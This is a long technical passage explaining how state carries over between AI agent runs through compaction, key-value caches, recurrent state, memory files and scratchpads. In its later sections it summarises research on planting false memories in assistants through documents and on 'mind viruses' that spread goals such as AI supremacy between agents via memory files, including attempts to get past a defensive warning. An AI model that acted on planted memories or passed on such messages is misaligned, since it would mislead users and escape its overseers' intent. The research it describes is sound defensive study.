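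A stored history can include reasoning that never reached a later run. Someone who looked only at the stored record would conclude that the reasoning had carried over. OpenAI provides a response field for diagnosing when reasoning has been removed, and that field matters more than the record for judging whether reasoning persisted.

OpenAI's compaction is harder to inspect than Claude Code's. It returns an encrypted item, not meant for people to read, that carries forward the main points of the earlier state and reasoning in fewer tokens. A programmer could read a plain-text summary to check whether the sorting suspicion was still there, but with the encrypted item they have to ask the model or watch what it does.

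OpenAI distinguishes between new and resumed sub-agents much as Anthropic does. In OpenAI's beta Multi-agent feature, the main agent is named "/root" and a reviewer under it might be "/root/reviewer". One action creates a sub-agent, and another gives more work to an existing sub-agent and starts or resumes its turn. Interrupting a sub-agent does not delete its context. In a related service for building agents, OpenAI gives each sub-agent its own ID and lets developers look through saved records of its turns.

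### One reviewer, three settings

Suppose the programmer continues Monday's session on Thursday, nothing has been compacted, and the parent asks for another review of the search page. The information the reviewer starts with depends on how the parent launches it.

| | New | Resumed | Forked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role instructions | The reviewer's | The reviewer's | The main agent's |
| Monday's report | Only what the parent puts in the task message | Yes, as its own earlier message | Yes, as the parent received it |
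| The rejected sorting suspicion | No | Yes | No |
| The search page as it was on Monday | No | Yes | Only if the parent read or wrote it |
| The programmer's conversation with the parent | Only what the parent puts in the task message | Only what the parent puts in its messages | Yes |

If the rounding bug is still in the code, all three may report it, and their reports could look alike. The reports are more likely to differ if the programmer fixed the bug on Tuesday and mentioned the fix to the parent.

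If the task message is only "review the search page", a new reviewer reads the corrected file and has no reason to bring up page counts. It might suspect a problem with the sorting and spend a few minutes on it, as Monday's reviewer did.

A resumed reviewer starts with the faulty version of the page in its context. Unless it reads the file again and finds the correction, it may repeat Monday's warning about a bug that no longer exists. That mistake would be much better evidence of carried state than a correct report, since the reviewer could not have got the warning from Thursday's code.

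A forked reviewer has the programmer's statement that the bug is fixed, so it may accept this and look for problems elsewhere. If the fix was wrong, for example because it adds an empty last page, the fork is more likely to miss the problem than a new reviewer whose context doesn't mention the fix. The programmer wanted the reviewer's judgement to be free of the main conversation's assumptions, but a fork starts with all of them.

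## Activations and the key-value cache

Resuming Monday's reviewer restores the text it worked with. While the reviewer was running, the model also computed many intermediate values that never appear in a transcript, and the servers temporarily kept some of them in the key-value cache. If such values could outlast a run and contained information missing from the text, they would carry state that nobody could find by reading files.

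### What the model computes for each token

Activations are the intermediate values a language model computes as it processes text. In a transformer, the design most language models use, each token starts as a vector, a long list of numbers that the model looks up in a table. The vector then goes through the model's layers in order, and each layer adds its output to it.

Information moves from earlier tokens to later ones through attention. Each layer has several attention heads. For the token at position $j$, a head multiplies the current vector $h_j$ by three matrices of weights to get a query, a key and a value:

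$$q_j = h_j W_q, \qquad k_j = h_j W_k, \qquad v_j = h_j W_v$$

(Real models also rescale $h_j$ first and rotate the query and key by an amount that depends on the position.) The head then compares the query at position $p$ with the key of every token up to $p$ and averages their values, giving more weight to better matches:

$$\text{head}_p = \sum_{j \le p} \alpha_{pj}\, v_j, \qquad \alpha_{pj} = \frac{\exp(q_p \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d})}{\sum_{i \le p} \exp(q_p \cdot k_i / \sqrt{d})}$$

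Here $d$ is the number of entries in a key. The layer adds the heads' results to the token's vector. A small network then takes only this token's vector as input and adds its result to it. After the last layer, the model turns the final token's vector into probabilities for the next token.

To process the next token, the model needs the keys and values of all the earlier tokens but nothing else from them. The server therefore stores the keys and values in the cache and discards the queries, attention weights and other vectors.

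### How large the cache gets

The cache grows by the same amount with each token:

$$\text{bytes per token} = 2 \times L \times n_{\text{kv}} \times d \times b$$

The 2 stands for one key and one value, $L$ is the number of layers, $n_{\text{kv}}$ is the number of key-value heads in each layer, and $b$ is the number of bytes per number. A model with 80 layers, 8 key-value heads, 128 entries per key and 2 bytes per number needs $2 \times 80 \times 8 \times 128 \times 2 = 327{,}680$ bytes for each token. A context of 100,000 tokens then takes about 33 GB, or around 40% of the memory of an 80 GB graphics processor.

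Some designs need far less memory per token. *Durable Agentic AI Sessions in GPU Memory*, an article for people who run AI servers, gives about 0.035 MB per token for OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-oss 120B, roughly a ninth of the figure in the example above. Half of that model's layers use only a limited stretch of recent text.

At four bytes each, 100,000 tokens take up 400 KB, so the cache in the example is about 80,000 times larger than the text it comes from. A reader might guess from this that the cache contains a lot that the text doesn't.

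### Why an exact cache adds no carrier

That guess is wrong for an exact cache, meaning one that the model computed from precisely the tokens now in the context. The argument has three premises:

1. The weights are the same when the model computes the cache and when a later run uses it.
2. The weights and the tokens up to a position determine every key and value at that position.
3. The saved record contains all of those tokens in order.

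If all three conditions hold, anyone with the model and the record can recompute the cache. The cache is then derived state, and passing it to a later run would provide no information that the run couldn't get from the transcript.

The weights stay the same only until the developer releases a new version of the model. The new version can't use the old cache, though it can still read the old transcript.

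The premise about keys and values follows from the equations. At the first layer, $h_j$ comes from the embedding table, so the token determines it. The layer's output at position $j$ depends only on positions up to $j$, so the tokens also determine the vectors that enter the second layer, and the same reasoning applies to every later layer. Qasim, Zhang and colleagues (2026) set out this induction in *The Residual Stream Is All You Need* and conclude that the cache makes the model faster but carries no additional information. Only the choice of the next token is random, and the chosen token goes into the record.

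This also applies to plans, such as the rhyme in Beckmann and Butlin's example. If the server lost the cache just before the rhyming line and the same model reprocessed the poem from the start, it would compute the same plan again.

The premise about the record fails most easily. If a service omits reasoning tokens from the record a developer receives, the cache may contain entries for text the developer does not have.

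If someone deleted a transcript while its cache still existed, the cache would be the only copy, but an ordinary run still couldn't read it. Anthropic's *Prompt caching* explains that the service finds cache entries by a cryptographic hash of the prompt, so only an identical prompt can match. A request must therefore already contain the deleted text to reuse its cache.

Two reviewers started a minute apart can therefore share cache entries for their common instructions, and two forks can share entries for the parent's whole conversation. This passes no information between the agents, because each would have computed the same entries on its own.

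The content of a cache entry is derived state, but the entry's existence reveals that somebody sent that text recently. OpenAI warns developers about "cache-hit probing", in which a person submits candidate prompts and watches for cache hits to learn whether matching content was already cached. An agent that could send such requests could learn a little about an earlier run, and that information would count as carried state. The agent would have to supply each guess itself and would get only a yes-or-no answer. The code reviewer has no tool for sending these requests.

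### Deleting the cache and recomputing it

If the argument is right, deleting the cache and recomputing it from the tokens should leave the output unchanged. Qasim and colleagues tested this on six models with between 135 million and 4 billion parameters. They generated 30 tokens with the cache and 30 without it, always taking the most likely token, and the outputs matched exactly on all six models. Some layers look back only over a sliding window of recent tokens. To rebuild a key in those layers, the software also needs the key's position within the window, but it can get this by counting tokens, so the position adds no information from the earlier run.

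*The Illusion of Equivalence* (2026) reports that in 16-bit arithmetic, outputs with and without the cache diverged for every model, decoding strategy and input in its experiments. They diverged because using the cache changes the order in which numbers are added, and rounding can make the sum depend on that order. In the 16-bit format FP16, for example, 2048 + 1 rounds back to 2048, so adding 1 twice still gives 2048, but adding 1 + 1 first and then 2048 gives 2050. When two candidate tokens are almost tied, such a difference can change which one is chosen. In 32-bit arithmetic, the divergence was at least eight orders of magnitude smaller.

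The results are compatible because Qasim and colleagues' proof assumes that both computations perform their operations in the same order, and 30 tokens leave few chances for a near-tie. Rounding does let an earlier run affect a later one, since a leftover cache entry could occasionally change a word. But rounding can't pass on a finding, so Thursday's reviewer could not learn about page counts this way.

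Anyone repeating this test should also compare several outputs produced without deleting anything, to see how much they vary anyway. OpenAI says identical requests may produce different outputs, with or without caching. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic lets customers clear the cache by hand, so a tester has to wait for it to expire. Anthropic's responses include a count of tokens read from the cache, which should be zero once the cache has expired.

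### How long providers keep caches

| Service and setting | How long a cache entry lasts |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, default | At least 5 minutes after the last use |
| Anthropic, extended | At least 1 hour after the last use |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.6 and later, default | At least 30 minutes |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.6 and later, extended | At least 12 hours |
| OpenAI, earlier models, in memory | Usually 5 to 10 minutes without use, at most 1 hour |
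| OpenAI, earlier models, extended | Usually about 30 minutes, at most 24 hours |

OpenAI limits cache retention to 24 hours, so no entry could last from Monday to Thursday. Anthropic holds entries only in memory and deletes them promptly, though not immediately, after they expire. Each use resets the expiry time, so a busy team could in principle keep the reviewer's instructions cached all week, but every request that did so would contain those instructions anyway.

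Providers keep caches to save money and time. At OpenAI's usual rates, ten requests that share a long prefix cost 2.15 times as much as processing that prefix once, compared with ten times without caching. When the cache expires, the customer loses the discount but not the work. *Durable Agentic AI Sessions in GPU Memory* points out that any copy of the model can rebuild the cache from the history that the agent resends. The cache is also rebuilt this way when the parent resumes Monday's reviewer on Thursday.

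### Entries that outlast their text

A key-value cache is no longer exact if software removes text from the context but keeps the entries for later tokens. The model attended to the removed text when it computed those entries, so they still contain information from it.

*Cache-to-Cache* (Fu, Min and colleagues, 2025) demonstrated the effect with worked examples placed before a question. A model answered 58.42% of questions correctly without the examples and 63.39% with them. When the researchers let the model read the examples and the question, then deleted the examples' cache entries, accuracy was 62.34%, so roughly four fifths of the benefit had already reached the question's entries.

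In *MEMENTO*, Kontonis, Zeng and colleagues at Microsoft (2026) trained models to divide their reasoning into blocks and write a short summary, called a memento, after each one. The software then deletes the block's cache entries to save memory but keeps the memento's entries, which the model computed while it could still attend to the whole block.

The researchers tested whether those entries contain more than the memento's words by running a model based on Qwen3-8B on 30 problems from the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition. In the normal condition, the software kept the original entries. In the other, the model wrote each memento as before, but the software then recomputed its entries from only the prompt and the mementos so far. Recomputing the entries lowered accuracy from 66.1% to 50.8%. Some of this drop may have occurred because the model had trained only on mementos computed with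 their blocks in view.

A second experiment avoids that problem. The researchers put a random five-digit passcode into one block and trained a small network, called a probe, to read the digits from the mementos' cache entries. The probe recovered 60 to 70% of the digits from that block's memento, even though the memento's text had nothing to do with the passcode. From the next memento, which the model wrote after the block was gone, it recovered 26.7% with the 8-billion-parameter model and 23.0% with a 32-billion-parameter one. Guessing would give 10%, and the probe's result on a memento from before the passcode was also 10%. So some information about the digits had passed from one memento's entries to the next without appearing in either text. But a probe can find information that the model never uses, so this result alone doesn't show that such traces change what a model does.

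Agents that edit their own context face the same problem. In *Budgeted KV-Cache Repair for Evolving Contexts*, Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) placed two facts with the same key in a long context and deleted one, which changed the correct answer to a later question. Cache entries before the deleted fact were still valid, but later entries still depended on that fact. Recomputing 2% of the later entries, chosen for relevance to the question, gave correct answers in 89.6 to 100% of cases across five models. Even when the answer is correct, most of the later entries still depend on the deleted fact.

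Such a trace could reach a later run only if someone saved the retained entries and loaded them into the same model, or saved the deleted text and the exact order of deletions so that software could replay the process. The text left in the context is not enough to recreate the trace. In *MEMENTO*, the entries last only for a single uninterrupted generation.

The prompt caches of Anthropic and OpenAI don't provide this route, because they require the whole prefix to match. After compaction, entries after the first changed token no longer match, so a suspicion about sorting that the summary leaves out does not survive in the prompt cache. But if a harness saved retained key-value entries with the transcript, the suspicion could influence a resumed reviewer without appearing anywhere in its context.

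### Agents that pass caches to each other

Claude Code's sub-agents report in text. In research systems, agents can skip the text and hand over the cache itself.

Fu and colleagues did this with two different models. Both models read the same question. A trained network called a fuser then converts the first model's cache into a form the second can use and blends it into the second model's own cache, and the second model answers. Average accuracy was 6.4 to 14.2% higher than for the individual models and about 3.1 to 5.4% higher than when the first model wrote out its analysis as text. In one pairing, an answer took 445 milliseconds instead of 1,596.

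The first model writes no text in this arrangement, so its contribution never appears in a transcript. Its cache is still derived state, but recomputing it requires the first model's weights and the fuser as well as the question. An investigator with only the second model and the text could not reproduce the result.

*Latent Collaboration in Multi-Agent Systems* (Zou, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) describes LatentMAS, a system that removes text from agents' reasoning as well as their communication. At each step, an agent takes the vector from its last layer, adjusts it with a fixed matrix, and feeds it back in as the next input instead of choosing a token. After up to 80 such steps, the software copies the agent's keys and values from every layer and places them in front of the next agent's own. In one arrangement, a planner, a critic and a refiner work this way, and only a fourth agent, the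 solver, writes text.

Across nine benchmarks, the system was up to 14.6% more accurate than single models and agents that communicate in text, and it generated 70.8 to 83.7% fewer tokens. However, on one set of easy science questions, the 8-billion-parameter version scored 98.8%, while agents using text scored 99.1%.

The cache grows with each handoff. *Task-Oriented Key-Layer KV Communication for Efficient Latent Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) describes each handoff as containing all the entries inherited from earlier agents, plus those from the current agent's prompt and reasoning steps. The solver therefore receives the planner's contribution even if the critic and refiner added nothing about it. By the definition used here, the planner has carried state forward to the solver, and reading messages would not reveal it because the agents send none.

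Replaying the process could still recover the planner's cache. Zou and colleagues' reasoning steps involve no random sampling, so the same prompts, weights, matrix and number of steps should produce the same vectors, apart from rounding differences. But recomputing a deleted cache from the visible text alone would omit every reasoning step.

A planner's cache can affect a run on another day only if an operator saves the cache, or the sequence of vectors it was computed from, and loads that into a compatible model. Compression makes reconstruction harder. *When Less Latent Leads to Better Relay* (2026) proposes shrinking the cache before each handoff. If the shortened cache keeps only some of the entries, these may depend on others that no longer exist anywhere.

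*SkillMem* (2026) adds an external store of skills to a system based on LatentMAS. If an operator kept such a store between tasks, it would be more likely to carry persistent state than a cache that agents hand over during a single task. Sharing caches is also far from standard practice. In *Multi-Agent Memory from a Computer Architecture Perspective*, Yu, Ni and colleagues (2026) write that multi-agent systems still lack a principled protocol for it.

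### Recurrent layers

Some models replace part or all of their attention with recurrent layers. Such a layer doesn't keep a key and value for every token. It has a state of fixed size, which it updates as each token arrives:

$$s_t = f(s_{t-1}, x_t)$$

A toy version with a single number is $s_t = 0.9\,s_{t-1} + x_t$. After 50 more tokens, a token's contribution has shrunk to $0.9^{50}$, or about 0.5%, of its original size, but it never reaches zero. Many different sequences could produce the same final number, so the state does not preserve the text. Real layers use large arrays and learned update rules, but they compress in the same way.

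Recurrent state is derived state as long as the full token sequence still exists, because the model can recompute it by reading the sequence again from a blank state. It is harder to edit than a key-value cache, however. Software can return a cache to an earlier point by dropping the later entries, but a recurrent layer mixes all the tokens it has read into one state, so the software needs a snapshot from that point or has to run the model over the text again. If a system discards old text and keeps the state, the state may be the only remaining trace of that text.

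Zhoubian and colleagues classify recurrent state as long-term memory and the key-value cache as short-term memory. These labels describe how far back in a sequence information can still influence the model, so they can mislead when the question is whether state persists between runs. Even a state that spans a million tokens disappears at the end of the run if the server discards it.

For Monday's recurrent state to affect Thursday's reviewer, the server would have to save it and start the new run from it instead of from a blank state. The same survey lists a 2026 method called Memory Caching that stores snapshots of recurrent state, so saving such a state is technically possible. A reviewer started from Monday's snapshot could be influenced by anything it read that day, including the sorting code, even if its new context contained only Thursday's task message. (Some newer designs go further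 and alter the model's parameters during use, which makes them a question about weights.)

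## Memory stores and scratchpads

A memory store keeps an agent's notes for later runs. It is designed to make findings from Monday available to a reviewer on Thursday, which a prompt cache can't do.

Suppose the programmer adds the line "memory: project" to the reviewer's definition file before Monday's review. As before, the reviewer finds the rounding bug, and it suspects the sorting code but finds nothing wrong there. This information must pass through several steps to reach Thursday's reviewer, and each step can lose some of it.

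### From a finding to a later review

The reviewer has to save a note, the store has to keep it, something has to bring it into Thursday's context, and the model has to use it. Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Memory*, a study of false memories planted in AI assistants, write this route as two equations:

$$\mathcal{M}' = \mathcal{M} \cup W(U, \mathcal{M}), \qquad y = G(U', R(U', \mathcal{M}'))$$

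Here $\mathcal{M}$ is the store before the earlier session and $U$ is that session's input. The function $W$ selects what to write. In the later session, with input $U'$, the function $R$ selects which notes to return, and the model $G$ produces the output $y$. Information in $U$ can reach $y$ by this route only if $W$ writes it and $R$ returns it.

The losses at each step compound. If the reviewer saves 80% of its findings, retrieval returns 70% of the saved findings when they are relevant, and the model acts on 75% of those, then only 42% of the findings ($0.8 \times 0.7 \times 0.75 = 0.42$) make any difference later, even though each step works most of the time.

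Saving usually discards the most. In Claude Code the model itself decides what to write down. Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project* explains that the main agent doesn't save something in every session, and that it chooses notes by whether they would be useful in a future conversation. A reviewer choosing in the same way might write "the search page rounds its page count down" and leave out the sorting code, since that suspicion came to nothing. Its searches and most of its reasoning would be lost too. (And if the reviewer was wrong about the bug, the note will be wrong as well.)

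In some systems, a separate program, rather than the agent, decides what to store. This program is often built on another model and monitors the conversation. The memory store can then contain a note that the agent never chose to write, and the agent's transcript will contain no reason for it.

Notes can also change while in the store. Claude Code prompts a sub-agent to tidy its main notes file when the file gets too long, so a reviewer that runs on Wednesday might shorten or delete a note from Monday. A reviewer that runs on Thursday would then see only the shortened version, or no note at all.

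### Scratchpads in the context and in files

"Scratchpad" can mean working notes kept in the context or in a file, and the difference matters for persistence because a file can outlast the context.

A scratchpad in the context is text the model writes while it works, such as the reasoning it produces before an answer. After the run it survives only in the transcript, so a later run can normally get it only by resuming the earlier one. In Claude Code, this scratchpad is extended thinking. Anthropic notes that sub-agents have followed the main conversation's thinking setting since version 2.1.198. Before that version, sub-agents ran with thinking switched off, so they could lack this scratchpad even when their parent had one.

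An agent writes a scratchpad file by calling a tool. The file stays on disk after the run, and any agent with access can open it. The tool call also appears in the transcript, so an investigator can find out which run saved the text and when.

A report that the reviewer "wrote in its scratchpad that it would check the sorting again next time" could refer to text in the context or in a file. If the sentence was in the context, a new reviewer on Thursday ordinarily has no access to it. If it was in a file, Thursday's reviewer can read it by opening the file. Text moves from the context to a file only if the model writes it again in a tool call or the harness copies it. Agents can also leave notes where nobody provided a store, such as in code comments, and those notes work like any other shared file.

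### Memory directories in Claude Code

The "memory" line in a definition file takes one of three values, which determine where the notes are stored and which later runs can read them.

| Value | Where the notes are | Which later runs can get them |
|---|---|---|
| user | A folder in the user's home directory | Sub-agents with the same name in any of the user's projects |
| project | A folder inside the project, suitable for version control | Sub-agents with the same name in this project, including on colleagues' machines |
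| local | A folder inside the project, meant to stay out of version control | Sub-agents with the same name in this copy of the project |

Anthropic recommends "project" as the default because a team can then share what its sub-agents learn. A reviewer on a colleague's computer could warn about page counts the first time it runs there, using a note that arrived with the project's files. Someone who searched that computer for an earlier run would find none.

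Under each setting, the notes go into a subfolder named after the sub-agent. If the programmer rewrites the reviewer's instructions but keeps the name, the new role therefore starts with the old role's notes. Changing only the name leaves the reviewer with the same instructions but an empty memory, unless somebody moves the folder.

The harness puts the first 200 lines or 25 KB of MEMORY.md, whichever comes first, into the system prompt, along with instructions for using the directory. The two limits coincide at an average of 125 bytes per line, or about 125 characters of plain English. Notes in full sentences are often longer, so the size limit can cut the file off well before line 200. New notes are therefore safest at the top of the file.

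The harness doesn't load the other files in the directory, so the sub-agent has to open them. Anthropic advises users to tell the sub-agent to check its memory before it starts and to save what it learned when it finishes. Two runs with identical notes can therefore differ because the user included that request in only one of them.

Loading a note doesn't guarantee that the model will follow it. Anthropic describes the main agent's memory files as context, not enforced configuration, and tells users who need to block an action to use a script that runs before the tool call. A reviewer agent with a note to report only serious bugs may still comment on indentation.

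### Loading by rule and searching by similarity

Claude Code loads the same lines of MEMORY.md whatever the task. This works for a few pages of notes, but a store with thousands of notes won't fit in the context. Systems with stores that large usually search them and load only what seems relevant.

In a similarity search, a small model turns every note into a vector when the system saves it. When a new task arrives, the same model turns the task's text into a vector $q$, and the system compares it with the vector $n$ of each note:

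$$\text{sim}(q, n) = \frac{q \cdot n}{\lVert q \rVert \, \lVert n \rVert}$$

It then adds the $k$ highest-scoring notes to the context. Whether Monday's note is included now depends on how the parent words Thursday's task. "Review the search page" should match a note about the search page quite well, but "Check that everything is ready for release" may not, even though the bug matters just as much for that task.

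Returning more text from a memory store can help an agent answer questions about a user, but it can also reveal more of what the user might have wanted to keep private. Chen, Zhang and colleagues tested this in *Deployment-Time Memorization in Foundation-Model Agents*, using 500 sets of past chats and Gemma 3 12B, an open-weight model. When the store held users' original messages, the agent correctly answered 66% of questions about the user with six chunks of text returned, up from 46% with one. A questioner could also extract about 90% of the random codes the researchers had planted in the chats, up from 47%.

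Even so, related tasks can start with different notes. In *Memorix*, Zhang, Song and colleagues (2026) tested three memory systems on 19 records of earlier work that were relevant to 48 coding tasks. At the first attempt, the best system delivered 79% of the shared material to every relevant task, and the worst delivered 58%. Between 8% and 27% of the related tasks needed at least one more attempt, and some never got the material. The researchers had a reason to look for weaknesses in this kind of search, because they designed Memorix, which chooses a project's files in advance, as an alternative to it. The coverage figures are still useful for judging claims about persistence. If one sub-agent "remembers" a bug and another doesn't, their tasks may simply have been worded differently.

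Loading by rule is more predictable, but what gets loaded depends on the harness. Claude Code reads instructions from CLAUDE.md and not from AGENTS.md, a file name that many other coding agents use. Zhang, Song and colleagues gave Claude Code the same rules under each name, with nine tasks and four runs of each. It followed the rules in 32 of 36 runs with CLAUDE.md and 14 of 36 with AGENTS.md. Eight of those 14 runs involved two rules that another agent had followed every time without seeing any rules, so compliance alone is weak evidence that an agent read the rules.

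Delivering a rule didn't guarantee compliance either. One rule was labeled in its own text as the highest priority, but no harness or model in the test followed it in any of the four runs.

Stored information can also do harm when it is out of date. In another experiment in the same paper, agents writing code for the machine-learning library Torch passed 75.6% of tasks with documentation for the right version, 71.1% with no documentation, and 37.8% with documentation for other versions. A reviewer that trusts a note written before the code changed could make similar mistakes, though the experiment tested reference documents rather than an agent's own notes.

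### Private and shared stores

A Claude Code memory directory is private to one agent name, but every run under that name can write to it. If a reviewer agent running on Thursday gets information about the page counts from a note there, an earlier reviewer run or a person editing the file probably wrote it.

More agents can write to other stores. The main agent's notes belong to the repository, and separate working copies of the repository share one directory, so main agents on different branches can leave notes for one another. Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* quotes a customer whose document-checking agents use memory to record common issues across sessions, which the customer says made the checks 30% faster. When several agents write to one store, a later agent may know about an issue without knowing which of them found it. Showing that an agent remembers its own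 earlier work would require a record of which agent wrote each note.

### Tests over linked sessions

Many memory tests check whether an agent can answer questions about an old conversation. *Benchmarking Agent Memory in Interdependent Multi-Session Agentic Tasks* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces MemoryArena, a benchmark that tests whether stored information helps an agent act. It has 701 tasks, each divided into sessions that depend on earlier ones. In a shopping task, for example, the agent buys six products over six sessions, and each has to be compatible with the earlier purchases. In a travel task, people join a group trip one at a time, and a newcomer may want a hotel rated higher than an earlier traveller's.

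Before each session, the system gives the agent either its full history or whatever a memory system returns. After the session, the system adds the agent's new actions and their results to the store. The main comparison used GPT-5-mini as the agent. The table shows the share of tasks it solved with four of the set-ups.

| What the agent got from earlier sessions | Shopping | Travel | Web search | Mathematics | Physics |
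|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full history in the context | 1% | 0% | 6% | 21% | 50% |
| Notes from Mem0, a system that extracts and stores facts | 0% | 0% | 24% | 18% | 25% |
| Results of a keyword search | 0% | 0% | 28% | 18% | 40% |
| Results of a similarity search | 0% | 0% | 23% | 25% | 50% |

Searching the history helped most in the web-search tasks, where the records were longest, averaging about 122,000 tokens per task. It didn't help with shopping or travel. The physics figures come from only 20 tasks, so the gap between 25% and 50% is five tasks. The pattern was similar with a stronger agent, Claude Sonnet 4.6. The best search system raised web-search success from 6% to 35%, while shopping success fell from 13% to 4% or less. Newer models would probably score higher overall.

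Retrieval can miss a record that an agent needs. In one shopping task, an agent had bought a compact soundbar and then needed a television wall mount. The compatibility rules required an articulating mount with a compact soundbar and excluded a low-profile one. A keyword search returned the rules but not the purchase record, so the agent had no information about which soundbar it had bought, and it chose a low-profile mount. The same model bought the right mount when it had the full history.

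More history isn't always better, though. In one travel case, a memory system's summary of about 3,000 characters included the price of another traveller's lunch, and the agent used that price to choose a restaurant correctly. When given about 20,000 characters of history that included the same price, the agent chose a restaurant that broke the price limit.

The comparison doesn't include an agent that gets nothing from earlier sessions, so the table can't show how much memory contributed to success. In a further experiment that comes closer to measuring this, He and colleagues gave the agent the correct results of all earlier sessions and short descriptions of useful methods. Success rose by 16 percentage points from 26% in mathematics, by 5 points each in travel and web search, and by less than 2 in shopping. The mathematics result is good evidence that information from earlier sessions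 can improve later work. In the other tasks, most failures remained even when the agent had the information it needed, because it didn't use it well or because the tasks were hard for other reasons.

### Notes before a wipe and behaviour after it

MemoryArena's stores mainly carry facts and methods. In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) studied whether goals and beliefs can spread through such stores. They define a mind virus as an idea or goal that makes the agents that adopt it pass it on to others. Only one of the paper's two main experiments tests whether notes affect a later run.

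In the coding experiment, six agents shared a software project for 30 turns each. One had instructions to spread an idea, such as a love of whales or the supremacy of AI over people, and could only send messages. The other five had ordinary coding tasks, and each had a private MEMORY.md file. At the end, these five got a warning that their context was about to be wiped and one last turn to write down what was important to them. A language model then graded each file from 0 to 3, and an agent counted as converted only if its file scored 3.

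The idea of AI supremacy spread among agents running DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen 3.5 32B and Gemini 3 Flash, but not among those running Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 or Claude Haiku 4.5. Harmless ideas spread more widely, and a group of Haiku agents began designing a project to translate whale sounds.

The experiment by Papadopoulos and colleagues measures what agents write to their memory files. No later run started from those files, so the scores can't show whether the notes would have changed anything. The researchers chose the files partly because they work as a kind of hidden scratchpad, which should make them more likely to reflect an agent's real goals. That is debatable, because the agents were told that only their final notes would persist and were asked to record what a future self should know. Notes written for that purpose may contain whatever the agent had recently been discussing. The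 measure can also miss an effect when agents don't write anything. In one version of the experiment, DeepSeek's agents generally failed to write to memory, which the researchers attributed mainly to limited ability.

The chain experiment does measure an effect on a later run. Two agents exchanged messages for up to ten turns each. If the second agent's files then contained the idea and would probably lead it to spread the idea further, the researchers wiped its context, restarted it with only its files, and paired it with a new agent to see whether the restarted agent passed the idea on.

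Each agent had a MEMORY.md file, which it had to open with a tool, and a SOUL.md file, which the harness inserted directly into the system prompt. In tests where the message asked agents to carry out a particular action, the next agent took up the message in 55% of cases when the restarted agent had stored it in SOUL.md, and in 17% when it had stored it in other files. In 68% of the cases involving other files, the restarted agent never properly passed the message on, which accounted for most of the failures in that group. According to the researchers, these agents often overlooked or dismissed the instructions in their files.

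The agents chose where to write, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. An agent that put the message in an ordinary file may have been less persuaded to begin with. Still, the size of the gap and the agents' behaviour in the transcripts suggest that whether a note loads automatically matters a lot.

The content also changed as it passed from agent to agent. One message began with the claim that AI agents depend on America's technology industry. Several agents later, it was about depending on Linux computers. A message could keep spreading while the original belief faded, unless it included an instruction to copy it word for word.

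Papadopoulos and colleagues also tried the ideas from the coding experiment in the chain. Two failed to reach the first new agent and one usually died out after a few steps, but three lasted through ten steps. When questioned, however, the restarted agents in those three chains expressed the original belief only weakly, and more weakly as the chain went on. A note can therefore keep a behaviour going without passing on much of the belief behind it.

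The researchers added a one-paragraph warning to the agents' SOUL.md files. It described mind viruses and told the agents not to comply with requests to do something and pass it on. None of the messages that asked for an action spread after that. The researchers then tried to develop messages that would get past the warning. They tested more than 150 on Claude Haiku 4.5, and none got further than one agent. In many cases the warned agent persuaded the other agent to remove the message from its own file. Such a warning may be less effective against messages that spread without openly asking to be copied, since the researchers' method rarely produced that kind.

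### False memories and incomplete deletion

The agents in the chain got their messages from other agents, but notes can also come from a document that somebody wrote to mislead an assistant. Pulipaka and colleagues tested whether a web page or shared file could make an assistant store a false statement about its user, such as a preference the user never had, and whether that statement would affect later conversations.

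The study tested separately whether models stored false memories and whether they used them later. The storage test used 700 combinations of a document and a false memory. Storage rates varied greatly between models. GPT-5.5 stored the false memory in up to 99.8% of cases, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 stored only 15 of the 200 that were meant to influence its actions. The test of later use ran 400 new conversations without the original document, so that only the stored memory could have an effect.

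*Hidden in Memory* reports that once an assistant had retrieved a false memory, it took the action the attacker wanted in 60 to 89% of evaluations, depending on the model. The paper's conference abstract gives the same range as a share of successful injections, which would be a stronger result because a stored memory must still be retrieved to have any effect. For writing, retrieval and use combined, the paper reports that false memories changed the assistant's conversation as intended in 41.0 to 73.9% of evaluations in one set-up.

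Carried state can include a "memory" of something that never happened, so a memory about the user that sounds accurate doesn't prove that the user said it.

Deleting a note may not end its influence. Chen and colleagues stored chats containing random codes, had a model summarize them, and saved the summaries in the same store. They then deleted the codes from the original messages only. In a test on 50 sets of chats, the codes could still be recovered from the summaries in about 20% of cases, the same rate as when nothing had been deleted. The rate fell to zero when the system also rewrote the summaries, removed them or blanked out the codes in them.

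The rate was no higher than 20% because most summaries had already dropped the codes. Across the larger test, condensing messages into key facts cut extraction by about 60% but reduced correct answers about the user by only about 5 percentage points. Random codes make the result clear because they are easy to search for, but an ordinary fact can survive as a paraphrase, which would be harder to find and delete.

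The same thing could happen in the reviewer's directory. Suppose Monday's reviewer described the bug in a separate file and added a one-line summary to MEMORY.md. If the programmer deletes only the separate file, Thursday's reviewer will still start with the summary in its prompt. An investigator who checked only whether the separate file was gone would wrongly rule out the memory store.

### Stored goals

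A store can hold facts, instructions and stated goals, because an agent can write them down. For example, Monday's reviewer might leave the note "my goal is to get the sorting code rewritten", and Thursday's reviewer might read it and argue for a rewrite.

Models are trained to follow instructions in their context, and Thursday's reviewer would probably argue for a rewrite in much the same way if the programmer had written the note. Its arguments therefore don't show that it has the goal as its own, or has had it since Monday. Removing the note doesn't settle this either. If the new reviewer then stops arguing for a rewrite, the goal depended on the note, but if it continues, something else must account for the goal, such as the state of the code or the model's own tendencies.

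Agents can also reject or forget instructions in their own files. In the chain experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.6 started with a message in its SOUL.md that told it to spread that message. It refused, deleted the text and warned the other agent. Agents running other models had the message in their files but got distracted by leftover coding tasks and forgot to pass it on. In both cases, the stated goal persisted into the later run and entered the agent's context, but the agent didn't pursue it.

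## Shared files, tool-made artifacts and other traces in the environment

Most of what a coding agent writes goes into the project it is working on and stays there whether or not the agent has a memory store. If a sub-agent fixes a rounding bug on Monday and adds a test for it, another sub-agent working on Thursday starts from the corrected code, and the test fails if its changes bring the bug back. The first sub-agent's work affects the second's even though it left no note.

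### A compiler built in 2,000 sessions

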